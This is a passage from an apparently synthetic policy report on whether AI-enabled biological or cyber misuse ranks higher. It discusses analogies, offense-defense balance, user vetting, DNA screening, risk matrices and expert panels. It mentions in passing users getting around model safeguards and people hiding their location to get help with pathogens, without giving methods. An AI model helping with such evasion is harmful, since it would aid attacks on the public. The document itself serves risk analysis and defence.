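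Suppose an analyst argues that a model with strong biology skills will lead to biological attacks because a model with strong cyber skills led to cyberattacks. To support the analogy, the analyst has to identify what produced the cyberattacks, for instance that the model supplied a skill the attackers lacked, and then ask whether a lack of skill is also what stops people from carrying out biological attacks. It doesn't matter that the same company built both models or that both alarmed governments.

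The philosopher John Norton objects that no formal rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on local facts. Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, but he thinks his requirements still help an advocate and a moderately sceptical critic find what they disagree about. He also expects analogies only to show which ideas are worth exploring, so one that passes both tests may justify no more than an experiment.

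### Measuring a scenario against a past event

A past event can indicate the scale of a scenario that would do its damage in the same way. Several people who work on biological risk pointed The Irish Times to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They worry that AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups.

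Aum Shinrikyo is good evidence that a private group may want to kill large numbers of strangers and can get as far as an attack. But the group used sarin in Tokyo, which doesn't pass from person to person, so the attack tells us little about how many people an epidemic would kill. It can neither support nor refute the assumption in Righetti's model that each engineered epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, roughly 190,000 times as many as died in Tokyo.

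For cyber, the usual comparison is NotPetya, malware that Russia used against Ukrainian businesses in 2017 and that spread around the world. It looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, puts the damage at more than $10 billion. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, $10 billion is equivalent to about 700 deaths.

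NotPetya was costly because it spread by itself and made recovery difficult. A gang that locks the files of one city's hospitals for ransom has reasons to avoid both, since it needs victims who can pay and who believe they will get their files back. The $10 billion damage figure is therefore a bad starting point for estimating harm from the hospital attack, but a reasonable one for malware that spreads from network to network.

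COVID-19 can help analysts estimate how the response to a biological attack would go, even though it was not an attack itself. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024), in *The New Bioweapons*, compare it to a penetration test, in which a bank hires experts to break into its own systems. The comparison works for the response because people need vaccines and hospital beds whether a virus came from nature or from a laboratory. It doesn't show how likely an attacker is to produce such a virus. An attacker could also make the outbreak worse than COVID-19 by choosing where and when it starts, or could fail because the pathogen doesn't spread as intended.

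The choice of event can decide which domain looks worse. If an analyst compares NotPetya with COVID-19, which killed millions of people, biology looks far worse. But NotPetya looks worse than the anthrax letters of 2001, which Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* describes as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. An analyst should show both comparisons, because the first matches events that spread by themselves and the second matches deliberate attacks.

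Past events are most useful for checking estimates made by other means. If a colleague estimates that one cyberattack would cost $5 trillion, the analyst can ask why it would be 500 times as costly as NotPetya. There may be a good answer, but the estimate shouldn't go into a ranking without one.

### Seven differences between biology and cyber

Analogies between cyber and biology depend mainly on seven features. The last column of the table shows how each feature should change an estimate of biological misuse risk that is based on experience in cyber.

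| Feature | Biology | Cyber | Change to the biological estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottlenecks | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | Few | Lower chance of success |
| Frequency of attacks | Very rare | Constant | Fewer attempts |
| Speed of feedback | Often days or longer | Often immediate | Slower progress, later warning |
| Self-spread | Yes, if the pathogen is contagious | Only some malware | More harm per success |
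| Ease of repair | Slow, through vaccines and treatments | Often fast, through patches | More harm per success |
| Reversibility | Deaths and lasting illness are permanent | Often reversible, except for stolen data | More harm per success |
| Who gains more from the model | Probably attackers at first | Disputed | Uncertain |

Experts disagree widely about how much physical bottlenecks limit misuse. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, while Michael Montague, who works at two biology research organisations, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person working at night.

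Part of the barrier may also be temporary. SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from the laboratory trial in which novices with models did no better than novices without them. The models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Better models could remove the bad advice even if the laboratory work stayed the same.

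Biological attacks are rare partly because pathogens are bad weapons. As Olvera points out, attackers can't aim a contagious virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating their own side would reveal the plan. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. A model that makes biological weapons easier to build may also make these alternatives easier, in which case attackers would still have the same reasons to prefer the alternatives.

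Feedback affects how quickly models improve as well as how quickly attackers learn. Withers notes that developers can often check automatically, and at scale, whether a model has found and exploited a software flaw. They can use the results to train the next model. Most laboratory work cannot be checked this way, which is a reason to expect models to improve more slowly in biology.

The difference in reversibility is smaller than it looks. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reports that many scholars consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible, but warns that this may understate the value of the information attackers collect. A company that restores its files from a backup still can't make a stolen design secret again, and an attack on a hospital can kill patients.

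### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

An analogy between two domains may fail if a model mainly helps attackers in one and defenders in the other. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another, depending on factors such as who has access and what safeguards exist.

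The usual argument that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity is that a defender must protect every entrance, while an attacker needs only one. Withers adds that running the best models is becoming expensive. A company may be unable to afford them for its whole network, but an attacker can pay to use them on one part of it. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes, because a failed break-in may do them little harm, while a defensive program that shuts down the wrong server may halt a factory.

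Defenders have advantages too. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side. Those for the defender include that defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens inside them and can put several barriers in an attacker's way. An attacker may need only one way in to enter a network, but then has to get past every barrier between there and the target. Lohn concludes that cyber is too varied for a single answer. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he works, thinks defenders could gain more from AI if it reliably handles their overwhelming workload and they keep up with newly discovered flaws, but considers this far from guaranteed.

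The balance between attackers and defenders may also change as models improve. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled attacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In their model, when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first because they find gaps that defenders have missed. Once investment is high enough, further increases favour defenders.

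A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one that remains. The chance of a successful attack is then:

1 − (1 − p × (1 − p))¹⁰

The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that the defender can fix only half of the flaws it finds.

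| Chance of finding each flaw | Attack succeeds if defenders fix all they find | Attack succeeds if they can fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 99.9% |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools, attackers benefit first. Defenders benefit later if they can fix every weakness, but not if they can fix only half. An analyst who expects defence to win in biology because it may eventually win in cybersecurity has to show that people can repair biological weaknesses about as fast as they find them.

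Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* compares pathogens that exploit the body to attacks that exploit computer code, but notes that we don't understand bodies well enough, and can't change them enough, to make them nearly impregnable. Some of the defence therefore has to happen outside the body, by cleaning indoor air or stopping people from making the pathogen.

In *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), RAND researchers led by Casey Aveggio found five broad asymmetries between attack and defence in biology. Four favour the attacker: pathogens spread faster than vaccines reach people, attacks cost less than defences, defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and attackers can fail and try again. The fifth favours defenders, who have more money, equipment and access to open science.

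Some of these advantages are less secure than others. Air cleaning works against many pathogens, so defenders don't need 1,500 separate defences. Retrying an attack is also harder in biology than in cyber, because each attempt takes time and may leave traces police can find. The attacker's advantage in speed is more durable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" but thinks future technology could shift the balance, according to *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance (pt 1)*.

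The balance between attackers and defenders also doesn't determine how many attacks happen. Even if biological attackers have the advantage once a pathogen is spreading, very few people may try to release one, for the reasons Olvera gives. In cybersecurity, defenders may stop nearly all attacks and still lose billions of dollars because criminals make so many attempts.

### Will biology have a "Mythos moment"?

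Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in the software behind power grids and hospitals, moved AI cyber risk to the top of the US government's AI agenda in 2026. Some experts now expect the same in biology. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which helps develop tests of dangerous capabilities, told The Irish Times that he was anticipating "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". He also mentioned the possibility of a large bioweapon incident within a year.

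SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* gives the fullest version of the argument. In cyber, models passed one milestone after another for years, and then a model became useful for serious attacks and took governments by surprise. Models are also improving in biology, as measured by an index that combines several of SecureBio's benchmarks, so governments should prepare for a similar surprise there.

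A "moment" could mean a sudden jump in what attackers can do or a sudden reaction by governments, and the analogy supports the first less well. A model that can write a cyberattack can often also run it, so cyber skill has an immediate effect. In biology, somebody still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. SecureBio itself expects dangerous capability to emerge along a spectrum rather than at a single threshold, which makes a sudden jump in real attacks less likely.

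The case for a political surprise is stronger, because such a surprise depends on how well governments prepare. Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Mythos so they could fix their systems before it became widely available. But when the company released Fable to the public two months later, officials feared that users would get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. The company withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. The government had to improvise over cyber risks, where tests are relatively clear, so it could easily have to improvise again over biological risks.

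Evidence of gradual progress doesn't refute either prediction, because steady gains can still take a model past the point where it completes an attack. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found "steady, incremental progress" in AI tools for biology during spring 2026. Cyber progress also looked steady on AISI's 32-step network range, where average results rose over several months.

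Protein design is a useful second case because, like biological attacks, it depends on laboratory work. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks says that about one in a thousand designed proteins worked in real life in 2022, and that the best tools had raised this to about half by 2025. Success rates can therefore rise about 500-fold in three years even where testing is slow. But those results came from professional laboratories, and the same researcher says that turning virus designs into viruses still requires considerable human labour.

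SecureBio's prediction would be easier to test if it named an event and a date. The event could be, for example, a government restricting a model's release because of its biology skills, or a laboratory trial finding that a model doubles novices' success rate. The restriction could happen without the trial result, because officials may react to benchmark scores alone.

### User vetting carries over in part

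OpenAI and Anthropic already limit their strongest cyber capabilities to vetted users. Vetting works because honest users can prove who they are, and because attackers who fail the check can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Honest users may be able to prove who they are even more easily in biology. At a Claude science event in June, according to The Irish Times, Amodei said that pharmaceutical companies already have procedures for handling dangerous biological material, and that AI developers could "piggyback on those protocols". Many security researchers work alone, without such procedures.

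The second condition holds only in part. The researcher in War on the Rocks points out that the most important tools for designing biological molecules are specialised models that cost far less to build than Claude or GPT. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model trained on the right biological data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Vetting the users of a general-purpose model does not stop someone who already has such a tool and knows how to use it.

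Vetting can still reduce the number of people with the necessary know-how. NTI found that AI coding agents are making computational biology easier, so a novice may need a general-purpose model to operate the specialised one. The novice may also want help with planning or laboratory problems. The analogy therefore supports vetting for those kinds of help, provided the checks work. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic has reported five cases of people hiding their country while seeking Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. A check that relied only on a user's apparent location would have been easy to evade. The analogy does not establish how much harm vetting prevents for its cost.

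### Controlled disclosure does not

In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a software flaw can tell the manufacturer privately and publish the details after a patch is available. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to defenders followed the same logic. This method works because someone can fix the flaw and send the patch to millions of computers. Publication may then encourage slow users to install it.

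Suppose a researcher discovers how to make a known virus more dangerous. She can tell a vaccine manufacturer, but a vaccine would take months or years to develop, test and distribute, and the published details could remain dangerous afterwards. Biology has no equivalent of the software patch that makes disclosure safe in cybersecurity, so the analogy fails Hesse's test as well as Bartha's.

The analogy with software security works better for the parts of biology that run on computers. If someone finds a way to get a dangerous order past DNA-screening software, the software's makers can fix the flaw and warn other companies before the method becomes public. The fix removes one way for an attacker to obtain material, although the human body remains as vulnerable as before.

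DNA screening is also a safeguard that an analyst might miss by looking only to cyber for ideas. Attackers can copy software for free, so cyber has no close equivalent to ordering a physical part that reveals what the buyer wants to make. According to the researcher in War on the Rocks, synthetic DNA is the only required supply that points to a particular type of virus. A Science article listed by Homeland Security News Wire reports that the US government has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

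### What a list of differences can prove

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, has criticised the analogy between biological risk and the risks of AI as a whole. Pathogens attack human bodies, which change little and which doctors have studied for centuries, while AI can do harm through computers, governments, courts and the economy. Health authorities have large budgets and clear rules for reporting disease, and a treaty bans biological weapons. AI had almost no equivalents when he wrote. Manheim finds the differences more compelling than the similarities, but still considers the comparison a useful analytical tool.

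A difference between two domains can matter for some conclusions and not for others. Suppose someone proposes that AI companies report serious incidents to a central authority, as doctors report certain diseases. A reasonable objection would be that disease reporting works because doctors can recognise a case of measles, while companies may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. The current lack of such an authority for AI is not an objection, because the proposal would create one.

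Manheim's point about the wider range of targets directly undermines another argument, that a few defensive measures could contain most AI harm as vaccines and clean air could contain many epidemics. Differences between natural hazards and those created by software are likely to last, while differences in law and funding may disappear. For example, California's SB 53 already requires developers of the largest models to assess and report some catastrophic risks.

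One reader replied to Manheim that cybersecurity is often a helpful analogy for biosecurity, for instance when thinking about DNA screening. Manheim agreed that it helps where biological safety depends on protecting information, but doubted that it works in general. He had heard that computer security experts often dislike comparisons between computer viruses and biological ones. The two could agree about screening and still disagree about viruses without deciding whether the fields were similar overall.

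### A checklist for using an analogy

The developer with eight people could use an analogy from cyber to decide whether to worry about novices in biology. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal with few technical skills who used Claude to develop and sell ransomware. Would a similar person carry out a biological attack with a model that is good at virology?

1. Name the shared cause. In both cases, the model would supply expertise that the attacker lacks.
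2. List the differences. The biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, gets slower feedback and may have no financial motive. A contagious pathogen would spread without further work.
3. State which way each difference pushes. The need for laboratory work lowers the chance of success, and the lack of profit lowers the number of attempts. Slow feedback lowers both, because failures take longer and may discourage people. Self-spread raises the harm from any success.
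4. Seek a second comparison case. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI models for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosives, according to The Irish Times. This supports the idea that AI helps violent groups, but also Olvera's view that they tend to choose conventional weapons.
5. Say what the analogy predicts. If expertise is the main barrier, developers should see more people without scientific training asking for dangerous help, and investigators should find more failed attempts before any successful attack. If neither happens as models improve, something else is stopping novices.

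After an afternoon's work, the developer would know that a virology score leaves out laboratory skill and the attacker's choice of weapon, both of which are important. It could also use past events to estimate the scale of the harm, to within a factor of ten or so at best. It still could not say whether biology or cyber should come first. If biological attacks succeed 10,000 times less often than cyberattacks but do 10,000 times as much harm, the two risks are equal, so a tenfold error in either number would decide the ranking.

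## Building a ranking and testing whether it holds

If a tenfold error can decide whether biology or cyber ranks first, the ranking method matters as much as the estimates. Analysts mostly place risks on a grid of probability and severity, ask a panel of experts to judge them by a fixed procedure, or compare estimated distributions of harm. Different methods can produce different rankings from the same evidence. A rank reversal occurs when a change of method alone switches which of two risks comes first.

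### Placing risks on a grid

A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. The analyst puts each risk in a cell, and the risks nearest the "likely and severe" corner rank highest. The UK government uses one for its public list of national risks. The current edition places 95 risks, including pandemics, floods and cyberattacks, on a five-by-five grid, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

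Every entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without a common rule, officials might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and security, so officials don't have to convert deaths into pounds. The drawback is that a disaster that is severe in one dimension can score the same as one that is severe in several.

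The likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and each of the three bands in between spans a factor of five. Officials judge malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats change faster. A danger with a steady 2% chance each year would fall in the middle band over two years (about 4%) but one band higher over five (about 9.6%). A biological attack and a cyberattack are both judged over two years, so their likelihoods can be compared directly. Neither can be compared directly with the likelihood of a natural pandemic, which the register puts at 5–25% over five years.

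The register also ranks scenarios, not harm domains. Its three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are in three different cells. AI has no cell because the government treats it as a long-term pressure and assesses it by a separate method. Officials then consider how AI changes the listed risks, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

### Cox's criticism and the reply to it

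Risk analyst Tony Cox has argued since 2008 that grids of this kind can put risks in the wrong order. In the simplest grid, which has two rows and two columns, the cut-off between low and high might be 10% for probability and $10 billion for loss.

| Chance | Loss | Cell | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $9.9 billion | Low probability, low severity | $891 million |
| 11% | $0.5 billion | High probability, low severity | $55 million |

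The grid ranks the 11% risk above the 9% risk, although the 9% risk has an expected loss 16 times as large. The 9% risk falls just short of both cut-offs, and the grid does not record how close it came.

On this grid, the cells alone show which of two risks is greater only when one is low on both scales and the other is high on both. If each risk is equally likely to fall in any of the four cells, this happens for one pair in eight. Larger grids have the same problem. Cox found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, sometimes less than 10%.

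The errors are worst when severe risks tend to be rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random order can then be better than the grid's. Suppose, for example, that for every risk, the chance in per cent and the loss in billions of dollars add up to 15. The risks in the low-low cell run from 5% and $10 billion to 10% and $5 billion, and their expected losses lie between $500 million and $563 million. Every other risk, such as a 12% chance of $3 billion or a 3% chance of $12 billion, has an expected loss below $500 million. The grid therefore gets every comparison between the low-low cell and the other cells wrong, whereas a random order would get half of them right on average.

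Biology and cyber fit this pattern, since ordinary cybercrime is frequent and mostly small, while a biological catastrophe would be rare and enormous. The register's open-ended bands make the problem worse. Chances of 0.1% and 0.0001% both fall into its lowest band, even though one is a thousand times the other.

Defenders of risk matrices accept much of this. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, concedes that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda, but finds them very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's concern on records of infections from tainted blood, where the more severe harms were less frequent. They confirmed the problem but found that it had limited practical effect in that case, and they recommend that matrices inform but not determine decisions. *Problems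 with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data, which is also when nobody can check the result.

The reply is convincing when one risk is far more likely and far more severe than another, because a grid will show that quickly. It fails when the risks are close, though an analyst can reduce the problem by writing the estimated probability and loss beside each dot. In the example above, readers would then see 9% and $9.9 billion and could multiply them.

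### Asking a panel by a fixed procedure

Expert and public panels can rank risks that nobody has measured, but in an unstructured discussion, whoever describes their own subject most vividly tends to have the most influence. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) presents a procedure developed at Carnegie Mellon University to prevent this. Earlier exercises had described each risk in different terms, and few had checked whether a second group would produce the same ranking.

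In the Carnegie Mellon method, specialists first describe every risk on a standard sheet that lists the same attributes, such as expected deaths and the uncertainty in that estimate. Participants then rank the risks by overall judgement. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers use those weights to calculate a second ranking. Participants see where the two rankings differ, discuss the risks in groups and revise their rankings.

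The researchers tried the method on 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. In one trial with 218 risk managers, the rankings people made by overall judgement agreed reasonably well with those calculated from the weights they gave each attribute. Rankings were also similar from person to person, even where people disagreed about how much the attributes mattered. This is encouraging, but for a school, the specialists could fill in the sheets using ordinary accident and health data. For a biological attack that uses AI, they would have to guess the expected deaths, and the ranking would still depend on guesses however carefully the procedure combined them.

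*Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* later extended the method to accidents, disasters and terrorist attacks, which are harder to compare. The US National Academy of Sciences had already named comparative risk assessment as a priority for homeland security. Anyone who ranks risks using weights has to decide whose weights to use, because a panel of hospital managers and a panel of bankers could agree on every fact about a ransomware attack and an epidemic and still rank them differently.

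### What the 2026 Delphi study found

The largest structured ranking of AI risks so far is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, who recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts judged 24 risks, first assuming that nobody adds new protections ("business as usual") and then assuming that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts. In September 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the harm a risk would cause over the next five years. In October and again in November, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons and could revise their own. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

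Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are the five with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe in five years | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
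| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The study cannot rank biology against cyber because it puts both in one category, "Weapons and cyberattacks", which covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The 21% could come almost entirely from either cyber or pathogens. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with that category because it includes cyber-offence and weapons design, and Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They accepted broad categories because the survey was already long.

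Even the order of the five is mostly unsettled. All five intervals include 17.5%, though the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably real, since its interval would be roughly 2 to 15 points if the estimates were independent. The half-point gap separating dangerous capabilities from weapons and cyberattacks is too small to show which ranks higher. The intervals also show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they would be just as narrow if the whole profession were wrong.

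The severity scale has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in that range. The scale has no such gap for deaths, so a cyber scenario that causes mainly financial loss can fall between two levels, but a biological scenario that causes mainly deaths cannot.

Experts also seem to have interpreted the top level differently. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years of the survey. That interpretation counts the combined losses from thousands of ordinary crimes as a catastrophe. An expert who pictured a single attack costing $100 billion would have given a much lower probability, and the published average combines both interpretations.

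Averaging the levels also wrongly treats each step from 1 to 5 as the same size. Suppose the panel is evenly split between levels 3 and 4 for one risk, and gives another a 75% chance of level 3 and a 25% chance of level 5. Both have a mean of 3.5. If levels 3, 4 and 5 stand for losses of $10 million, $1 billion and $1 trillion, which lie inside their financial ranges, the expected losses are about $0.5 billion for the first risk and $250 billion for the second.

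The choice of statistic changes the study's results. AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, isn't among the top five risks by mean severity. But its chance of catastrophe fell by 8 points to 9% with mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%, above false information. MIT's online tool *Severity Rankings* lets users switch between the share of "catastrophic" ratings and the mean, so they can see how much the ranking depends on the statistic.

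### Comparing whole distributions

An analyst who has a range of estimates for each risk, as a simulation provides, can compare the two ranges directly without first reducing them to a cell or a level, but still has to decide what counts as "larger".

Risks A and B are invented examples. A has a median harm of $20 billion a year, with a 90% interval from about $6.7 billion to $60 billion, a factor of three either way. B has a median of $2 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $20 million to $200 billion, a factor of 100 either way. A resembles an estimate for a common crime with good records, and B resembles one for a rare attack that nobody has seen. Both follow a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that come from multiplying several uncertain factors.

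The spread of the bell curve, σ, is the logarithm of the factor divided by 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in each tail. That gives 0.67 for A and 2.80 for B. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2):

- A: $20 billion × e^(0.22) ≈ $25 billion
- B: $2 billion × e^(3.92) ≈ $101 billion

To find how often A is larger, the analyst divides the difference in log medians by the combined spread: ln(10) ÷ √(0.67² + 2.80²) ≈ 0.80. A standard normal distribution has 79% of its area below 0.80, so A exceeds B in 79% of pairs of random draws.

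| Statistic | A | B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $20 billion | $2 billion | A |
| Share of draws in which it is larger | 79% | 21% | A |
| Mean | $25 billion | $101 billion | B |
| 95th percentile | $60 billion | $200 billion | B |
| Chance of exceeding $100 billion | 0.8% | 8% | B |

Someone betting on which risk will turn out larger should choose A, but someone who wants to reduce expected harm should choose B, because it causes about four times as much harm on average. An analyst who reports only one of these statistics leaves one of these two people's questions unanswered.

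B's lead depends on very rare outcomes. About 72% of its mean comes from the 1.3% of draws above $1 trillion, and 40% comes from the roughly one in 850 draws above $10 trillion. More than half of all 500-draw simulations would contain no draw above $10 trillion, so a simulation of that size could easily greatly underestimate B's mean.

The analyst should therefore ask whether such losses are possible. If something limited B's harm to about $250 billion, the two means would be equal. The width of the interval matters just as much. Had the experts given B a factor of 30 instead of 100, its mean would drop to $17 billion, and A would come first on every statistic in the table except the chance of exceeding $100 billion and the 95th percentile, where the two would tie. The means are equal at a factor of about 40, so the choice between 30 and 100 determines which mean is larger, and few experts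 can say which factor describes their uncertainty about a biological attack.

The 79% figure also assumes that the two draws are independent. If both estimates use the same uncertain input, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack because of the model, the simulation should use the same value for both risks in each draw. Otherwise it may compare one risk calculated with many attackers to the other calculated with almost none.

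### Five changes a ranking should survive

An analyst can test a ranking by changing one part of the method at a time and then several together. Five parts are worth testing in any comparison of biological and cyber risks, because reasonable people disagree about each.

To test whether the ranking depends on the harm unit, the analyst ranks the risks by deaths alone, by money alone, and by both combined, using several monetary values for a death. If the order changes, the analyst publishes the break-even value at which two risks rank equally.

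Splitting a domain into many scenarios makes each one look small, which can change the ranking. In the cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues, the largest single kind of attack adds $19.2 billion a year, out of a total of $67.9 billion. A biological risk of $40 billion a year would rank above each kind of attack but below all of them combined.

The 2023 edition of the UK register shows the same effect. It grouped cyberattacks on different kinds of infrastructure together and rated their impact "moderate". But it had a separate entry for a failure of the national electricity grid, which a cyberattack could cause, and according to The Record it rated that impact "catastrophic". ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that the register rated cyberattacks as more severe than small-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, such as the Salisbury poisoning.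 That is correct for those two entries, but the ranking depends mostly on the second entry covering only small-scale attacks.

Risks can rank differently depending on whether the summary statistic is the mean, the median or the chance of exceeding some large loss, as A and B do.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about, so the panel differed from risk to risk and ranged from 34 to 163 people. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, which could raise the ranking of the risks whose specialists worry most. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list. The two questions were also worded differently, so the change of panel may not be the only cause of that gap.

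For the UK's risk register, the government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) makes the department or other body that owns a risk responsible for assessing it, and outside experts then challenge the result. A stronger test for biology and cyber would have the same people rate both, then have a second panel with a different background do the same. Forecasters would suit the second panel because domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a strong forecasting record do. A wider check could follow *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), which compares a deliberative ranking of homeland security risks with a survey of a representative sample of Americans.

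A ranking can depend on the time horizon. Suppose cyber misuse causes 60 points of harm every year, while biological misuse causes 20 this year and doubles each year after that. Cyber ranks higher over three years, with 180 points to biology's 140, but biology ranks higher over five, with 620 to cyber's 300. An analyst who can't defend one horizon should show the rankings for both.

Changing one part at a time can miss reversals that appear only when two parts change together, so the analyst should also test combinations. The next table combines three of the five tests for A and B. It assumes that all of A's harm is money and all of B's is deaths, valued first at $14.2 million each and then at $100 million. The higher value makes B's harm about seven times larger. B's uncertainty factor is 100 in the first panel and 30 in the second.

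| Statistic | Panel | Price of a death | A, $ billion | B, $ billion | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | First | $14.2 million | 20 | 2 | A |
| Median | First | $100 million | 20 | 14 | A |
| Median | Second | $14.2 million | 20 | 2 | A |
| Median | Second | $100 million | 20 | 14 | A |
| Mean | First | $14.2 million | 25 | 101 | B |
| Mean | First | $100 million | 25 | 709 | B |
| Mean | Second | $14.2 million | 25 | 17 | A |
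| Mean | Second | $100 million | 25 | 120 | B |

A ranks first in five of the eight combinations. This does not mean A has a 62.5% probability of being the greater risk, because the combinations are not equally reasonable and the analyst chose how many of each kind to include. It is more useful to know that A always ranks first on the median, and that B ranks first on the mean unless the second panel is right and the lower price applies. For a reader who cares about expected harm, the ranking therefore depends on the width of one interval and the price assigned to a death.

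This kind of testing can go too far. An analyst who tries enough odd units and panels can reverse almost any order, and a company that would prefer not to act has a reason to keep trying until the order changes. The analyst should write down the alternatives before seeing the results, and include only those an informed person would defend.

### When to use tiers or leave the order open

A numbered list implies a real difference between each risk and the next. If the differences within groups disappear under testing but the differences between groups remain, tiers represent the results more accurately. The US Department of Homeland Security had to prioritise cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, the department sought a consensus on which of them "stand out from the rest".

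The Delphi results also suit tiers. Three risks (weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation) are among the top five by mean severity, the experts' five most common concerns, and the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stays above 10% with mitigations. Competitive dynamics and false information are also in the top five by mean severity, but they are on neither of the other lists. The first three risks make a defensible top tier, although the data don't justify an order within it.

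Tiers can also separate risks that are nearly equal. If the analyst draws the line at a 10% chance of catastrophe, risks of 10.1% and 9.9% end up in different tiers, and Cox's criticism applies again. The analyst should draw the line where there is a wide gap between estimates. If there is no such gap, the analyst should publish the estimates and their intervals without tiers.

A full list is also of limited use for deciding spending. Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that when projects' uncertain benefits are correlated, funding them in priority order can give a worse result than choosing the best combination.

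For some pairs of risks, the right entry is "no order established". This applies when defensible methods rank the pair differently and the evidence doesn't favour one method, or when one of the estimates depends on something nobody has tested. It differs from "roughly equal", which means that good estimates of both risks are close. When no order is established, one risk may be a hundred times larger than the other, and the analyst can't tell which.

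The entry should name the disagreement and the evidence that would settle it. The developer with eight people could write: "We have not established whether biology or cyber ranks higher. Cyber ranks higher by median yearly harm, but biology ranks higher by mean yearly harm if the model gives novices substantial help in the laboratory, which we have not tested." A manager who reads this knows that another benchmark won't resolve the question but a laboratory trial might.

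## Choosing safeguards by the harm they prevent and what they cost

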